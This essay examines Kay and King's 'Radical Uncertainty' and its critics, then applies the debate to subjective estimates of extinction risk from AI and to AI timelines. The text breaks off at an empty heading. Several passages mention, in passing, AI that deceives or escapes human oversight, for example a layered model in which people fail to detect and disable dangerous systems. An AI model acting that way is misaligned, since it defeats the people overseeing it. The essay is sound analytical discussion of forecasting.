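# Kay and King's "Radical Uncertainty" and the dispute over numerical estimates of AI risk

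## What the book argues against subjective probabilities

*Radical Uncertainty* is by two British economists, John Kay and Mervyn King. Kay has held chairs at Oxford, the London School of Economics and the London Business School, and King was governor of the Bank of England from 2003 to 2013. Hachette published the British edition on 5 March 2020 with the subtitle *Decision-making for an unknowable future*; the American edition, published the same year, is subtitled *Decision-Making Beyond the Numbers*. Kay and King argue that most important decisions concern futures to which nobody can attach a meaningful probability, and that economists, bankers and governments do harm when they make the probabilities up. Critics of numerical estimates of AI risk use the same argument. Some draw on the book, but more arrive at the argument in other ways.

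Kay and King distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Resolvable uncertainty is the kind people can remove by looking something up, such as the capital of Pennsylvania, or can describe with a known probability distribution, such as the spin of a roulette wheel. Radical uncertainty is the kind neither method can resolve, and people who face it often do not know even what kinds of things might happen. It includes Nassim Taleb's "black swans", surprises that no one could have anticipated, and the wide middle ground between those and the events in an actuary's tables. Kay and King think most of life takes place in that middle ground. Their usual example is a pandemic. Before Covid-19, they wrote that people must expect an epidemic from a virus that did not yet exist. But in *Radical uncertainty*, an article from the first months of the pandemic, Kay says it makes no sense to ask how probable it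 was that one would break out in Wuhan in December 2019.

Kay and King argue against subjective probability, or credence, which is a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how strongly a person believes something, whether or not it is based on frequencies. Bayesians hold that rational beliefs can be expressed as such numbers, and that people should revise them by the rules of probability as evidence comes in.

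### From Knight to Savage

In 1921 the American economist Frank Knight separated risk, which people can measure, from uncertainty, which they cannot. John Maynard Keynes drew a similar line. As Kay quotes him, Keynes counted roulette and even the weather as barely uncertain, but said of the prospect of a European war or the price of copper twenty years ahead that "we simply do not know". His Cambridge colleague Frank Ramsey disagreed, because he thought people do have probabilities for such things and reveal them in the odds at which they will bet. Bruno de Finetti developed the same idea, and from the 1940s the economist Milton Friedman and the statistician L. J. "Jimmie" Savage helped give it axioms. By the 1960s Friedman was writing that Knight's distinction was not valid.

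What economists gained was a single recipe for every decision. The expected value of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

A venture with a 0.2 chance of gaining 100 and a 0.8 chance of losing 10 has an expected value of 20 − 8 = 12. If everyone has a credence about everything, the probabilities for such a calculation are always available. The completeness axiom guarantees this by assuming that a rational person has a preference between any two gambles that anyone could describe.

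Savage himself thought his theory applied only in "small worlds", where a person can list everything that might happen and the chance of each event. His son, Sam Savage (2020), recalls in *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* that he contrasted two principles, "Look before you leap" and "You can cross that bridge when you come to it", and sought a formal theory of the first. He wrote that planning even a picnic on that principle was utterly beyond human power. Kay and King complain that later economists dropped the restriction to small worlds. Sam Savage largely agrees, and he has no more faith than they do in big macroeconomic models. He still defends small models, arguing that a paper aeroplane teaches more about flight than a plastic replica that cannot fly. He promotes a modelling standard of his own, so he has a stake in this, but his defence holds regardless, because a narrative that nobody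 has checked against elementary probability can contain basic errors.

### The betting argument

Ramsey argued that a rational person should have a consistent set of credences, because anyone without one is open to a "Dutch book", a series of bets that loses money however things turn out. For example, suppose one ticket pays 1.00 if A happens and another pays 1.00 if A does not. Someone who prices each at 0.60 will pay 1.20 for the pair, but exactly one ticket pays, so they are certain to lose 0.20. Someone who prices each at 0.40 will sell the pair for 0.80 and then owe 1.00. Only prices that add up to 1 avoid a certain loss, and similar arguments yield the other rules of probability.

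King replies that sensible people decline most bets. In *Embracing Uncertainty*, a lecture at King's College, Cambridge, he takes this point from the musical *Guys and Dolls*. A gambler recalls his father warning him that one day a stranger will produce a sealed deck of cards and offer to bet that the jack of spades will jump out and squirt cider in his ear. His father told him not to take the bet, because he would end up with an ear full of cider. Someone who proposes a bet probably knows something the other person does not, and people who stay out of a market cannot lose money in it.

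The story is a weaker argument against credences than it looks. The stranger's offer is itself evidence, and a good Bayesian who hears it will raise their probability of cider and refuse. King does establish that betting odds are a poor measure of beliefs when the other party may be better informed. The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (2014), describe a method in which you stake nothing and nobody profits from your ignorance. You choose between winning a prize if a certain foreign leader falls by the end of the year and winning it if an experimenter draws a red marble from an urn of 30 red and 70 black. If you prefer the urn, you think the leader's fall is at most 30% likely. The experimenter then varies the share of red marbles until you no longer care which option you get, and that share is your credence.

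A person who declines bets can still be described by an imprecise probability, which is the range between the most they will pay for a bet and the least they will sell it for. Suppose someone will pay no more than 0.30 for the ticket on A and will not sell one for less than 0.70. Their imprecise probability for A runs from 0.30 to 0.70, and they refuse every price in between. No one can make a Dutch book against them. Selling a ticket on A at 0.70 is equivalent to buying a ticket on not-A at 0.30, so the most they will ever pay for the pair is 0.60, for a certain return of 1.00. Someone who refuses every bet has the widest possible range, from 0 to 1. *Review of the book John Kay and Mervyn King, Radical Uncertainty*, written for specialists in fuzzy logic, interprets the whole book this way. It takes radical uncertainty to be what remains when many probability distributions fit the evidence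 and nobody has grounds to pick one. The reviewer doubts that Kay and King would accept this translation. If it is right, though, their objection applies only to completeness and leaves the rest of probability theory intact.

Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that a range always implies a point. If you think 40% and 80% equally plausible, then ½ × 0.40 + ½ × 0.80 = 0.60, and you should act on 60%. This step depends on the equal weights, and Kay and King use an objection from Keynes against those. Someone who knows nothing about the size of countries has no reason to think a man more likely to live in France than in Great Britain, Ireland or the British Isles. But these three judgements cannot all hold, because the British Isles contain both Great Britain and Ireland. *Reading 'Radical Uncertainty'* (2026), by the statistician behind datascienceconfidential, answers that the contradiction disappears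 once you learn this, because you then revise your probabilities. That is true, but you still had to start from some list of countries, and a different list would have given you a different number.

### Outcomes that nobody can list

Probabilities must add up to 1 over all the possible outcomes, so assigning them requires a list of those outcomes. John Kay's *Ergodicity* (2022) asks what contingencies the risk modellers at Goldman Sachs were trying to avoid before 2008, or what full range of results the American intervention in Afghanistan could have had. datascienceconfidential reads Knight's uncertainty as not knowing the set of things that can happen, whereas under risk we know the set but not which of them will happen.

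The science writer Tom Chivers gave the fullest direct reply from the Bayesian side in a review for the website UnHerd, shortly before the book's release. Chivers (2020) points out that forecasters can assign some probability to outcomes they have not thought of. His example is a forecast of that year's Bolivian presidential election by the Good Judgment Project, political scientist Philip Tetlock's forecasting group. It gave Luis Arce 31%, Jeanine Áñez 27%, Carlos Mesa 23%, Luis Camacho 16%, and "someone else or another outcome" 3%. Chivers says that 3% may have been too low, but that this is an empirical question.

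Giving "another outcome" a probability of, say, 3% works well in a forecast. It isn't enough for a decision, because calculating expected value also requires a value for each outcome, and nobody can say what "another outcome" would be worth. In the cases that worry Kay and King, most of the harm may lie in that category.

In a toy calculation by datascienceconfidential, an observer does better by holding some belief in reserve for the unknown. Three states of the world have true probabilities of 1/30, 2/30 and 27/30, and the third has not yet occurred. A fourth state, which can never occur, holds the reserve. Each set of beliefs scores 1 minus the sum of its squared errors. An observer who divides all their belief between the two familiar states, in the right proportion, scores −0.26. One who puts half on the likelier of the two and holds half in reserve scores slightly better, at −0.25,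 which the blogger counts as a point for Kay and King's approach. But an observer who holds half in reserve and divides the other half one to two between the familiar states scores −0.15. The improvement therefore comes from the reserve, which a Bayesian can also hold.

### Processes that do not hold still

Actuaries can turn past deaths and car accidents into probabilities because the processes behind them are roughly stationary, meaning their statistical properties stay the same over time. Economies lack this stability. *What to Do About Radical Uncertainty* quotes Kay and King blaming the failure of economic models in 2008 on "the essential non-stationarity of a market economy". One cause of non-stationarity is that people react to forecasts. John Kay gives the example of mortgage lenders whose trust in the historical record of defaults led them to lend to borrowers unlike any in the record.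 Similarly, if people had foreseen the bankruptcy of Lehman Brothers, they would have behaved differently, and it would not have happened as it did.

Chivers accepts all this. An economist's paper about growth may affect growth, whereas an astronomer's paper about Venus does not affect Venus. But this is a reason to distrust frequencies taken straight from old data, and a subjective probability need not be such a frequency. A forecaster can start from a base rate, the frequency of an event in similar past cases, and then adjust for what has changed. Kay and King say that "I don't know" is the sensible answer to whether there will be another global financial crisis within ten years. Chivers counts about two such crises in the past century, and would start from the resulting base rate of 20% per decade and adjust it.

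Two cases are not much evidence. A stricter definition of a crisis might leave one and a looser one might include four, so the starting figure could be anywhere from 10% to 40%. The adjustment for changes in the banking system is a further guess. Even so, a range of 10% to 40% rules out a great deal. A pension fund that believed the risk was in that range would behave differently from one that believed it was 0.1%, and "I don't know" doesn't help the fund choose between them.

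### False precision

The book illustrates misplaced confidence with David Viniar, then chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs. According to Advisor Perspectives' *Living in a World of Radical Uncertainty* (2020), he told the *Financial Times* on 13 August 2007 that the bank was seeing "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". A standard deviation measures the typical distance from the average. Chivers reckons that if daily movements follow the normal distribution, or bell curve, a 4-standard-deviation day should happen about once a century and a 7-standard-deviation day about once in three billion years. A 25-standard-deviation day should never happen. Kay told Aviva Investors (2020) that Viniar meant, or should have meant, that events looked impossible under Goldman's model.

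The *Review of the book John Kay and Mervyn King, Radical Uncertainty* correctly objects that 25-standard-deviation moves are impossible only under a normal distribution. Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance, allows such a move as often as one day in 625. If the days were independent, three in a row would still happen at most once in about 244 million tries, so Kay and King's verdict on the model holds despite their error.

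This does not mean that the bank should have done without probabilities. Suppose its managers had been 99% sure of the model, and had thought that a ruinous loss had a one in a thousand chance if the model was wrong. The probability of ruin would then be at least 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000, however small the model's own estimate was. Nearly all of the risk comes from the chance that the model is wrong. Chivers reaches the same conclusion without the arithmetic, arguing that one should keep the models, widen the error bars, and never stake what one cannot afford to lose.

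King's newer examples are open to a similar reply. He objects to the British Covid-19 inquiry's finding that an earlier lockdown would have cut deaths in England's first wave by 48%, or about 23,000. He also objects to a budget that put public borrowing at £138.3 billion in one year and £67.2 billion five years later, and says the chance that these figures will prove exactly right is close to zero. That is no doubt true, but they are single figures given without probabilities, and a Bayesian would make the same complaint and ask for a distribution.

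A deeper disagreement concerns what such numbers mean. Kay considers the statement "the probability that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania is 0.7" meaningless, since Philadelphia either is the capital or is not (the capital is Harrisburg). A Bayesian agrees about the city but takes 0.7 to describe the speaker's confidence, so someone who offers an invented number is claiming very little. Kay worries that people will run many such guesses through a simulation and treat the spread of the results as a probability distribution, and Bayesians have no reason to disagree with him about that. Some of his admirers go further. Pablo Paniagua, in a favourable review for King's College London, wants people to "stop relying on probabilistic reasoning" about complex phenomena altogether, whereas Kay would still use models to illustrate scenarios and test how far they depend on their assumptions.

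### The bin Laden raid

Kay and King also hold that numerical probabilities can make a decision worse, and their chief example is a White House meeting in spring 2011. Barack Obama had to decide whether to send special forces to a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, where Osama bin Laden might be living. John Kay's *The Point Of Probabilities*, an extract from the book, gives the estimates Obama heard. The leader of the CIA team was 95% certain, most of the others said about 80%, and some went as low as 40% or 30%. Obama said, "This is 50-50." Later he complained of "probabilities that disguised uncertainty".

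Friedman and Zeckhauser take the remark to mean that Obama put the odds at about even. Kay and King reject that reading in a footnote and think he was saying that he had to decide without knowing. His words could mean either. Nobody in the dispute thinks the spread of unreconciled figures helped him. Friedman and Zeckhauser propose giving a president one figure, along with a statement of how much new intelligence might change it, which is relevant to whether to act now or wait.

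Chivers sketches where a figure could come from, though he admits the sketch is simplistic. Pakistan has about 32 million households, so a house picked at random has one chance in 32 million of being bin Laden's, and sightings or intercepted messages raise that chance. Under Bayes's rule, the odds after the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if bin Laden is there than if he is not. To get from one in 32 million to an even chance, that ratio has to be about 32 million. The result depends almost entirely on this ratio, which can't be looked up in any table, so the advisers' numbers were judgements throughout, as Kay and King say.

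The advisers' judgements may still have been useful. Let p be the probability that bin Laden was in the house, B the benefit of finding him, and C the harm of raiding the wrong house. The raid is worthwhile if pB is greater than (1 − p)C, that is, if p is greater than C/(B + C). If B is three times C, the threshold is 25%. The advisers' estimates, which ranged from 30% to 95%, are all above it, so they don't need to settle their disagreement. If B equals C, the threshold is 50% and the disagreement matters a great deal. John Kay would answer that the president's real question, whether to send in the SEALs, is vaguer than any forecast, and B and C are certainly no easier to measure than p. But the calculation shows which disagreements matter to the decision. The philosopher Quassim Cassam, in his review of the book, *John Kay and Mervyn King* (2021), refers readers to *How Spies Think* by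 David Omand, a former head of the British signals intelligence agency, for a more sympathetic account of Bayesian reasoning in intelligence work.

### What Tetlock's tournaments measured

There is a large body of evidence on whether numerical judgements of this kind are any good. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, ran forecasting tournaments in which teams put probabilities on political and economic events. Tetlock's Good Judgment Project won, and he called its best performers superforecasters. IARPA graded the forecasts by the Brier score, which in its simplest form is the squared difference between the probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting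 the probability they believe, because someone who believes p and reports r expects a score of p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r², which is smallest when r = p.

*False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022) reports that the Good Judgment Project's average scores over more than 400 questions were 25% to 70% lower than those of its rivals, which included a prediction market of intelligence analysts with access to classified information. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* gives separate figures for the project's lead, 30% to 70% over competing university teams and 25% to 30% over the analysts' market.

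Random House's page for Tetlock and Dan Gardner's *Superforecasting* quotes Kay calling it one of the most interesting business books of 2015. But *Radical Uncertainty*, by Chivers's account, mentions Tetlock briefly and dismisses him because his questions concern well-defined events and so leave no room for something altogether different to happen. Kay repeated the criticism in 2022, arguing that when Tetlock asks when airport security will next screen 2.3 million travellers a day, he sets aside the vaguer questions that decision-makers want answered.

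Chivers replies that vagueness is the problem. A pundit who calls a recession "likely" may mean 10% or 90%, and can never be proved wrong. Numerical forecasts can be checked for calibration, meaning that events given a 70% probability should happen about 70% of the time. He finds it odd that Kay and King recommend going back to "likely". He allows that they may disagree because he meets journalists who never commit themselves to a figure, while they meet financiers who believe their spreadsheets.

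The tournaments count against the broadest form of the book's thesis. Elections, wars and bond yields are not stationary, people react to forecasts of them, and each case is in some way unique, yet some people put numbers on them reliably better than others did. It is less clear how far this result extends, because IARPA's question-writers deliberately chose events that would resolve soon and that experts considered between 10% and 90% likely. Tetlock and colleagues, replying to an attack by Taleb rather than to Kay and King, concede that there are sound statistical reasons to expect the benefit of their methods to fall towards zero as events become rarer. They also concede that no one had tested their forecasters on extreme risks.

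Tetlock and colleagues do not accept that anyone can manage without probabilities. Society cannot prepare fully for every conceivable disaster, so it has to judge which are likelier or worse than others. This applies to King as much as to Taleb. King thinks that trying to quantify the risk of a pandemic would have got in the way of a useful discussion of how to prepare for one. Tetlock and colleagues ask what a prudent president would have done in the autumn of 2019 on revising the probability of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%, and whether a briefer with a measured record would have been easier to believe. Tetlock was by then preparing studies with Ezra Karger and Pavel Atanasov to test superforecasters and subject experts on indicators of existential risk.

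## Probabilities of human extinction from AI

P(doom) is a person's subjective probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* (2026), an essay against such numbers, traces the term to a late-2000s joke among rationalists, an online community devoted to clear reasoning. The term spread in 2023, after researchers signed an open letter about the dangers of AI.

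Critics disagree about what is wrong with the numbers. Some hold that there is no such thing as a probability of human extinction from AI. The Cosmos Institute accepts that the probability exists as a belief, but argues that nothing can correct it. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept probabilities for unique events in principle and object only to basing public policy on these estimates.

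### The estimates

Tetlock helped to organise the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, it ran from June to October 2022 and brought together superforecasters and experts on nuclear, biological and AI risks. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 0.25% or less and a quarter said 12% or more. Participants had months to persuade each other and a financial incentive to do so, but few changed their minds.

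The institute then brought together 22 people who disagreed about the risk (*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*). The concerned group, all experts, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The sceptics, mainly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. Narayanan and Kapoor note that many of the disagreements came from differences in worldview that go beyond AI.

The tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its figures are out of date. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Their median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high numbers, which raised the mean to 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares these researchers with people who chose to attend an event on AI risk at Harvard, and so were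 not a random sample. The audience's mean answer to a similar question was 50.5%.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) contains the newest expert figures, from a panel that answered between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The panel estimated the probability of a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, not the probability of extinction. The median expert gave such a catastrophe a 2% chance by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and a 10% chance if it is rapid.

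Some individuals give much higher estimates. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who put the probability of extinction at about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. The individual and survey estimates cover different outcomes, dates and conditions, so only part of the spread reflects disagreement about the same question.

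### Whether such a probability exists

Extinction from AI is a clear case of what Kay and King call radical uncertainty, so their argument implies that a figure such as 3% has no meaning.

Neither Narayanan and Kapoor nor the Cosmos Institute mentions *Radical Uncertainty*. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) cite it in *Dark Speculation* and agree that AI presents radical uncertainty because nobody can conceive of all the relevant harms, but they still propose a way to assign probabilities. They base it on an American programme that requires insurers to estimate their losses from terrorist attacks that have never happened, such as a car bomb that scatters radioactive caesium from a named street corner in Atlanta. They want some teams to write equally detailed stories of AI catastrophes, and separate teams of underwriters to estimate how likely and how costly each would be. Each round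 would include some events that nobody had imagined before, but no number of rounds can show how much remains unimagined. Kay and King would presumably like the stories and distrust the underwriting.

Even with an incomplete list of routes to extinction, a forecaster can still give extinction a probability, because humanity will either die out because of AI by 2100 or it will not. Similarly, a mechanic who can't list every possible fault can judge that an old car will probably break down this winter, though not by adding up the probabilities of individual faults. In *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2023) raises the harder problem that the question itself may be badly framed. Someone who asked a century ago whether humans would be extinct in a thousand years would not have considered humans who had merged with AIs. Ngo would therefore leave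 some probability for "this is the wrong question".

Vaden Masrani, a machine-learning researcher, draws on Karl Popper to reach a position close to Kay and King's. In 2020 he exchanged letters with someone named Mauricio about the philosopher Toby Ord, who had written that experts saw "something like a one in two chance" that AI would outperform humans at almost every task within a century. In *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, Masrani (2020) imagines a rival expert who puts the chance at 0.00001%, and he complains that nobody learns anything from either number. He wants experts to give numbers only when these come from counts or simulations, and to give arguments otherwise.

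Mauricio replied that superforecasters had made subjective probabilities work. Masrani answered that calibration is a fact about the forecaster. For example, the blogger Scott Alexander made 37 predictions for 2019, each with 80% confidence, and 31 came true. He could have shown the same skill by answering questions from a pub-quiz book, where the answers are already printed, so his record is not evidence of a probability in the future itself.

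Masrani is right about that, but the record is still useful. If the answers a quiz player gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, teammates should rely on them accordingly, even without a theory of objective probability. But this requires a record on similar questions, which nobody has for human extinction.

Alexander (2024), in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, also argues that such probabilities are useful. When Samotsvety, a team of leading forecasters, gives a 17% chance that Joe Biden will be impeached, an oil trader who relies on their estimates will do better over many such cases than one who picks other numbers. If critics refuse to call such an estimate a probability, Alexander would call it a "shmrobability", and he gives AI a 20% shmrobability of destroying all humans before 2100. The argument works well for impeachments, but it doesn't show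 that his own 20% has the properties that make Samotsvety's 17% useful.

Alexander accepts that people should treat numbers about AI more tentatively. He argues that someone who knew nothing should say 50%, and that anyone who finds this absurd must know something, for example that most technologies don't destroy the world. Masrani and his co-host Chugg attack the 50% in a podcast episode, *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability*. The 50% does fail in the same way as Keynes's example of the British Isles, because someone who considers extinction, permanent rule by machines, and continued human control equally likely will give extinction one third. But Alexander's argument doesn't depend on the 50%, since what people know about earlier technologies is a reason for a lower number wherever they start.

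### Whether anything can correct it

The Cosmos Institute's essay opens with John Graunt, a London merchant who worked out from parish records in 1662 that about 36 in every 100 children died before their sixth birthday. Anyone could check his figure against the next year's records. By contrast, someone whose p(doom) is 30% can say their estimate was consistent with the outcome whether AI goes well or badly.

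A single outcome can't refute a 30% chance of rain or of extinction, but a weather forecaster makes hundreds of forecasts that can be checked together. Survival can still provide evidence about some extinction estimates. Suppose you trust two people equally, and one says 70% within three years while the other says 1%. If the conditions they attached are met and humanity is still here three years later, the odds become 0.99/0.30, or 3.3 to 1, in favour of the second. Survival provides almost no evidence about low estimates with distant dates. Survival to 2100 would favour the median superforecaster of 2022 over the median AI expert by only 0.9962/0.97, or 1.03 to 1. This test can only count against high estimates, because nobody would be left to record extinction.

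Indirect evidence can raise or lower an estimate. Suppose you think a major AI disaster by 2035 has a 20% chance of happening, and you would put the chance of extinction at 30% if it happens and 5% if it doesn't. Your p(doom) is then 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%, and by 2035 it should have risen to 30% or fallen to 5%. The Forecasting Research Institute collects forecasts of events like this. Its median expert gives a 62% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage.

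The Cosmos Institute also wants researchers to test claims about AI that could turn out false, such as the claim that a particular training method produces deceptive behaviour. But it argues that no model connects the results of these tests to extinction. During the Covid-19 pandemic, epidemiologists put hospital data into models of the fatality rate and checked the models against actual deaths. In my example, the 30% and the 5% take the place of such a model, and nobody can check them.

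*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* also argues that two reasonable people can stay far apart on the probability of an unprecedented catastrophe, because there are no data to bring their estimates together. With asteroids, enough data will overwhelm whatever belief a person began with. Suppose one person starts with a yearly chance of impact of 1/2 and another with 1/100, and they treat these as records of one impact in 2 years and one in 100 years. After 10,000 further years with ten impacts, their estimates are 11/10,002 and 11/10,100, both about 0.11%.

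### Reference classes and layers of safety

Forecasters usually start from a reference class, the set of past cases from which they estimate an event's frequency. For car insurance, the choice of class is fairly harmless, and Narayanan and Kapoor suggest estimates might vary by 20% depending on the data an insurer uses. For extinction from AI, people have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these can be used to estimate how likely people are to build superintelligent AI or to lose control of it.

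Some Bayesians answer that they need no reference class because they are only reporting a belief. The philosopher Alan Hájek argued that the reference class problem affects every interpretation of probability applied to single events. The Cosmos Institute explains his point this way: you have to decide what kind of event you are judging before you can give it a number, and "new technology going wrong" suggests a different number from "species-level catastrophe". You can average over several classes, but then you have to justify the weights. A Bayesian who requires only that beliefs be consistent with each other avoids having to choose a class, but gives other people no reason to share the belief.

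Breaking the question into parts doesn't remove the difficulty, as Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, shows with a model by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne. In their model humanity has four layers of protection: AI may never become extremely powerful for technical reasons, humanity may ban the research, powerful AI may have goals that keep it from destroying us, or people may be able to detect and disable dangerous systems. Doom requires all four to fail. If you know nothing and give each layer an even chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, you get

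0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 6.25%

Grossi then points out that some oversight methods rely on aligned AI, meaning AI with the right goals, so they are useless if alignment has already failed. If they make up half of all oversight, the last layer fails 75% of the time and the estimate rises to 9.375%. (Grossi calls this an increase of roughly 33%, but it is 50%.) Dividing the methods further gives 10.4%. But there may be protections that nobody has thought of. Adding a layer for those, again with an even chance of failing, cuts the original 6.25% to 3.1%, and if that layer contains four separate protections, the result is 0.39%.

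Grossi concludes that we probably can't give the probability of doom as a number or even a range, except conditionally on the unknown layer. The claim about a number is persuasive if all we have is indifference, because every figure from 0.39% to 10.4% came from dividing the same ignorance in different ways. The claim about a range goes too far. An extra layer multiplies the answer by something between 0 and 1, so anyone with good reasons for the other four numbers still has an upper limit. Good reasons are hard to find, since the layers also affect each other. For example, Grossi suggests that a failed attempt to ban AI research could leave people with outdated methods of oversight.

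### Testing forecasters on rare events

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a track record can't earn trust for a forecaster's unexplained probabilities of rare events, though it might for other events. They support this with a thought experiment. Forecasters F and G answer separate sets of questions, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always states the true probability p. G does the same unless p is below ε = 0.01, in which case G states ε. Narayanan and Kapoor ask how many questions it takes before F has a 95% chance of scoring better than G.

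Under the logarithmic score, forecasters receive the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened. F and G differ only when p is below ε, and there F's expected advantage is

p ln(p/ε) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − ε)) ≈ p ln(p/ε) + ε − p

Integrating this from 0 to ε gives an average advantage over all questions of ε²/4, or 0.000025. Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance of the scores at about 0.1, so the noise in an average over N questions is about √(0.1/N). That noise shrinks to the size of the advantage when N reaches 160 million, which agrees with their estimate on the order of 100 million. For the Brier score, they get about a trillion questions.

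Nearly all of this noise comes from questions on which F and G behave identically. If both forecasters answer the same questions, it cancels. Their scores then differ only on the rare events, by ln(p/ε) when the event happens and by about ε − p when it doesn't. The variance of the difference, per question, is approximately

∫₀^ε p (ln(p/ε))² dp = ε²/4

which happens to equal the average advantage. For F to have a 95% chance of leading, the expected lead after N questions, Nε²/4, must be 1.645 times its standard deviation, √(Nε²/4). Hence

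N = 1.645² × 4/ε² ≈ 10.8/ε²

With ε = 0.01, that is about 108,000 questions. Only about 1,080 of them concern events with a probability below 1%, and the organisers could leave out the rest. The Brier score gives a similar result, about 8.1/ε², or 81,000 questions instead of a trillion.

Larger forecasting errors are easier to detect. Narayanan and Kapoor worry about a forecaster who says 1% when the true probability is one in a million. If that forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 independent events and none of them happens, the forecasts implied about a 5% chance of that result (0.99³⁰⁰).

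A tournament with a thousand independent rare events would be difficult to run, but it could show which forecasters inflate small probabilities, so Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong to call systematic overestimates of rare events undetectable. Forecasters who avoid this error might still be bad at judging the risk of extinction from AI, because skill at predicting rare floods or coups may not carry over. Narayanan and Kapoor make this point separately, arguing that nobody should believe a forecaster with an excellent record on elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year.

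They also suspect that scoring rules push estimates up. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0% about something that then happens, so they think an unsure forecaster should report the high end of their range. But in a footnote they correctly state that the forecaster does best to report the mean. Someone who thinks 1% and one in a million equally plausible should say about 0.5%. That is also the right number for calculating expected value, so reporting it isn't a bias. Their worry about selection is better founded, since people who already fear AI may be more likely to join the groups that make these forecasts.

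### Whether governments should use the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor argue mainly from political legitimacy. They say that a government that restricts the release of open AI models disadvantages people who would have benefited from them, and owes those people a justification they could reasonably accept. A forecast of 3% isn't such a justification if the forecasters can't explain how they arrived at it.

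A reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay replied that uncertainty about the risk also weakens the case against acting on it. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restrictions on AI development are likely to increase existential risk, which is a judgement about probabilities too. They want policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asks whether policies should also help if the risk is high. They also put the burden of proof on those who would limit freedom. This is a respectable political principle, but it doesn't follow from the unreliability of forecasts, and people who never agreed to run the risk could demand a justification too. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest against a policy based only on a survey average, which Alexander would not defend either. He compares a report that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% to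 a report that climatologists believe in global warming. People learn from the report about Bengio that an expert has found some arguments convincing, and they can then read the arguments.

Another commenter points out that a government needs to know how much a given policy would reduce the risk, and it can't learn that from p(doom). The 2026 panel's estimates of 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid come closer to what a government needs. But the gap of 8 percentage points is not the effect of slowing AI down, because a world in which progress happens to be slow may differ in other ways from one in which governments slow it down.

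Officials may also misunderstand the numbers. Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, bewildered experts by describing herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Ngo describes a different misunderstanding, in which some speakers report what their model of the world implies, while their listeners expect a figure that allows for the model being wrong. A speaker who says "90%" means that they see few ways for humanity to survive, but the listener hears a claim to predict the future with impossible accuracy, and they argue about that claim instead of about AI.

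Estimates may differ partly because some people adjust for doubt about their models and others don't. Suppose your model implies a 90% chance of extinction, you think it has an even chance of being badly wrong, and without it you would say 10%. With the same beliefs, you could report either 90% or 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 10% = 50%. Doubt about the model doesn't always lower the number this much, as a commenter on Ngo's post observes. If you would say 80% without the model, the adjusted figure is 85%.

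Ngo advises people to say that they see "vanishingly few plausible paths by which we survive", or to give the number and state that it leaves out this kind of doubt. The first option keeps the conversation on AI, but by Ngo's account one listener might take it to justify a 10% chance of catastrophe and another a 90% chance. He thinks this difference matters little in a first conversation, but it matters more to an official who has to decide how much to spend.

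## Forecasts of when AI will reach a given ability

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, such as winning a mathematics contest or doing every job more cheaply than people do. Timelines test Kay and King's thesis better than extinction estimates do, because many can be checked within a few years. AI progress also has the features that Kay and King think make probabilities useless. The process driving it changes over time, investors react to forecasts of it, and it depends on inventions nobody has made yet.

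In his Cambridge lecture in November 2025, King argued that we can imagine new technologies in general terms but can't predict the path they will take, and he called AI a good example. He thinks innovations are often not black swans, since people imagined travelling to outer space long before anyone did it. He is probably right about the path, but a forecaster can be wrong about every step towards a machine that does all human work and still be right about the decade in which it arrives.

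The American publisher's summary of Kay and King's book gives a harder example. In 2000 nobody, not even Steve Jobs, knew what a smartphone was, so nobody could have predicted how many people would buy one in 2020. AI forecasters partly avoid this problem by describing what a machine will be able to do without specifying what kind of machine it will be.

### Discoveries that nobody has made yet

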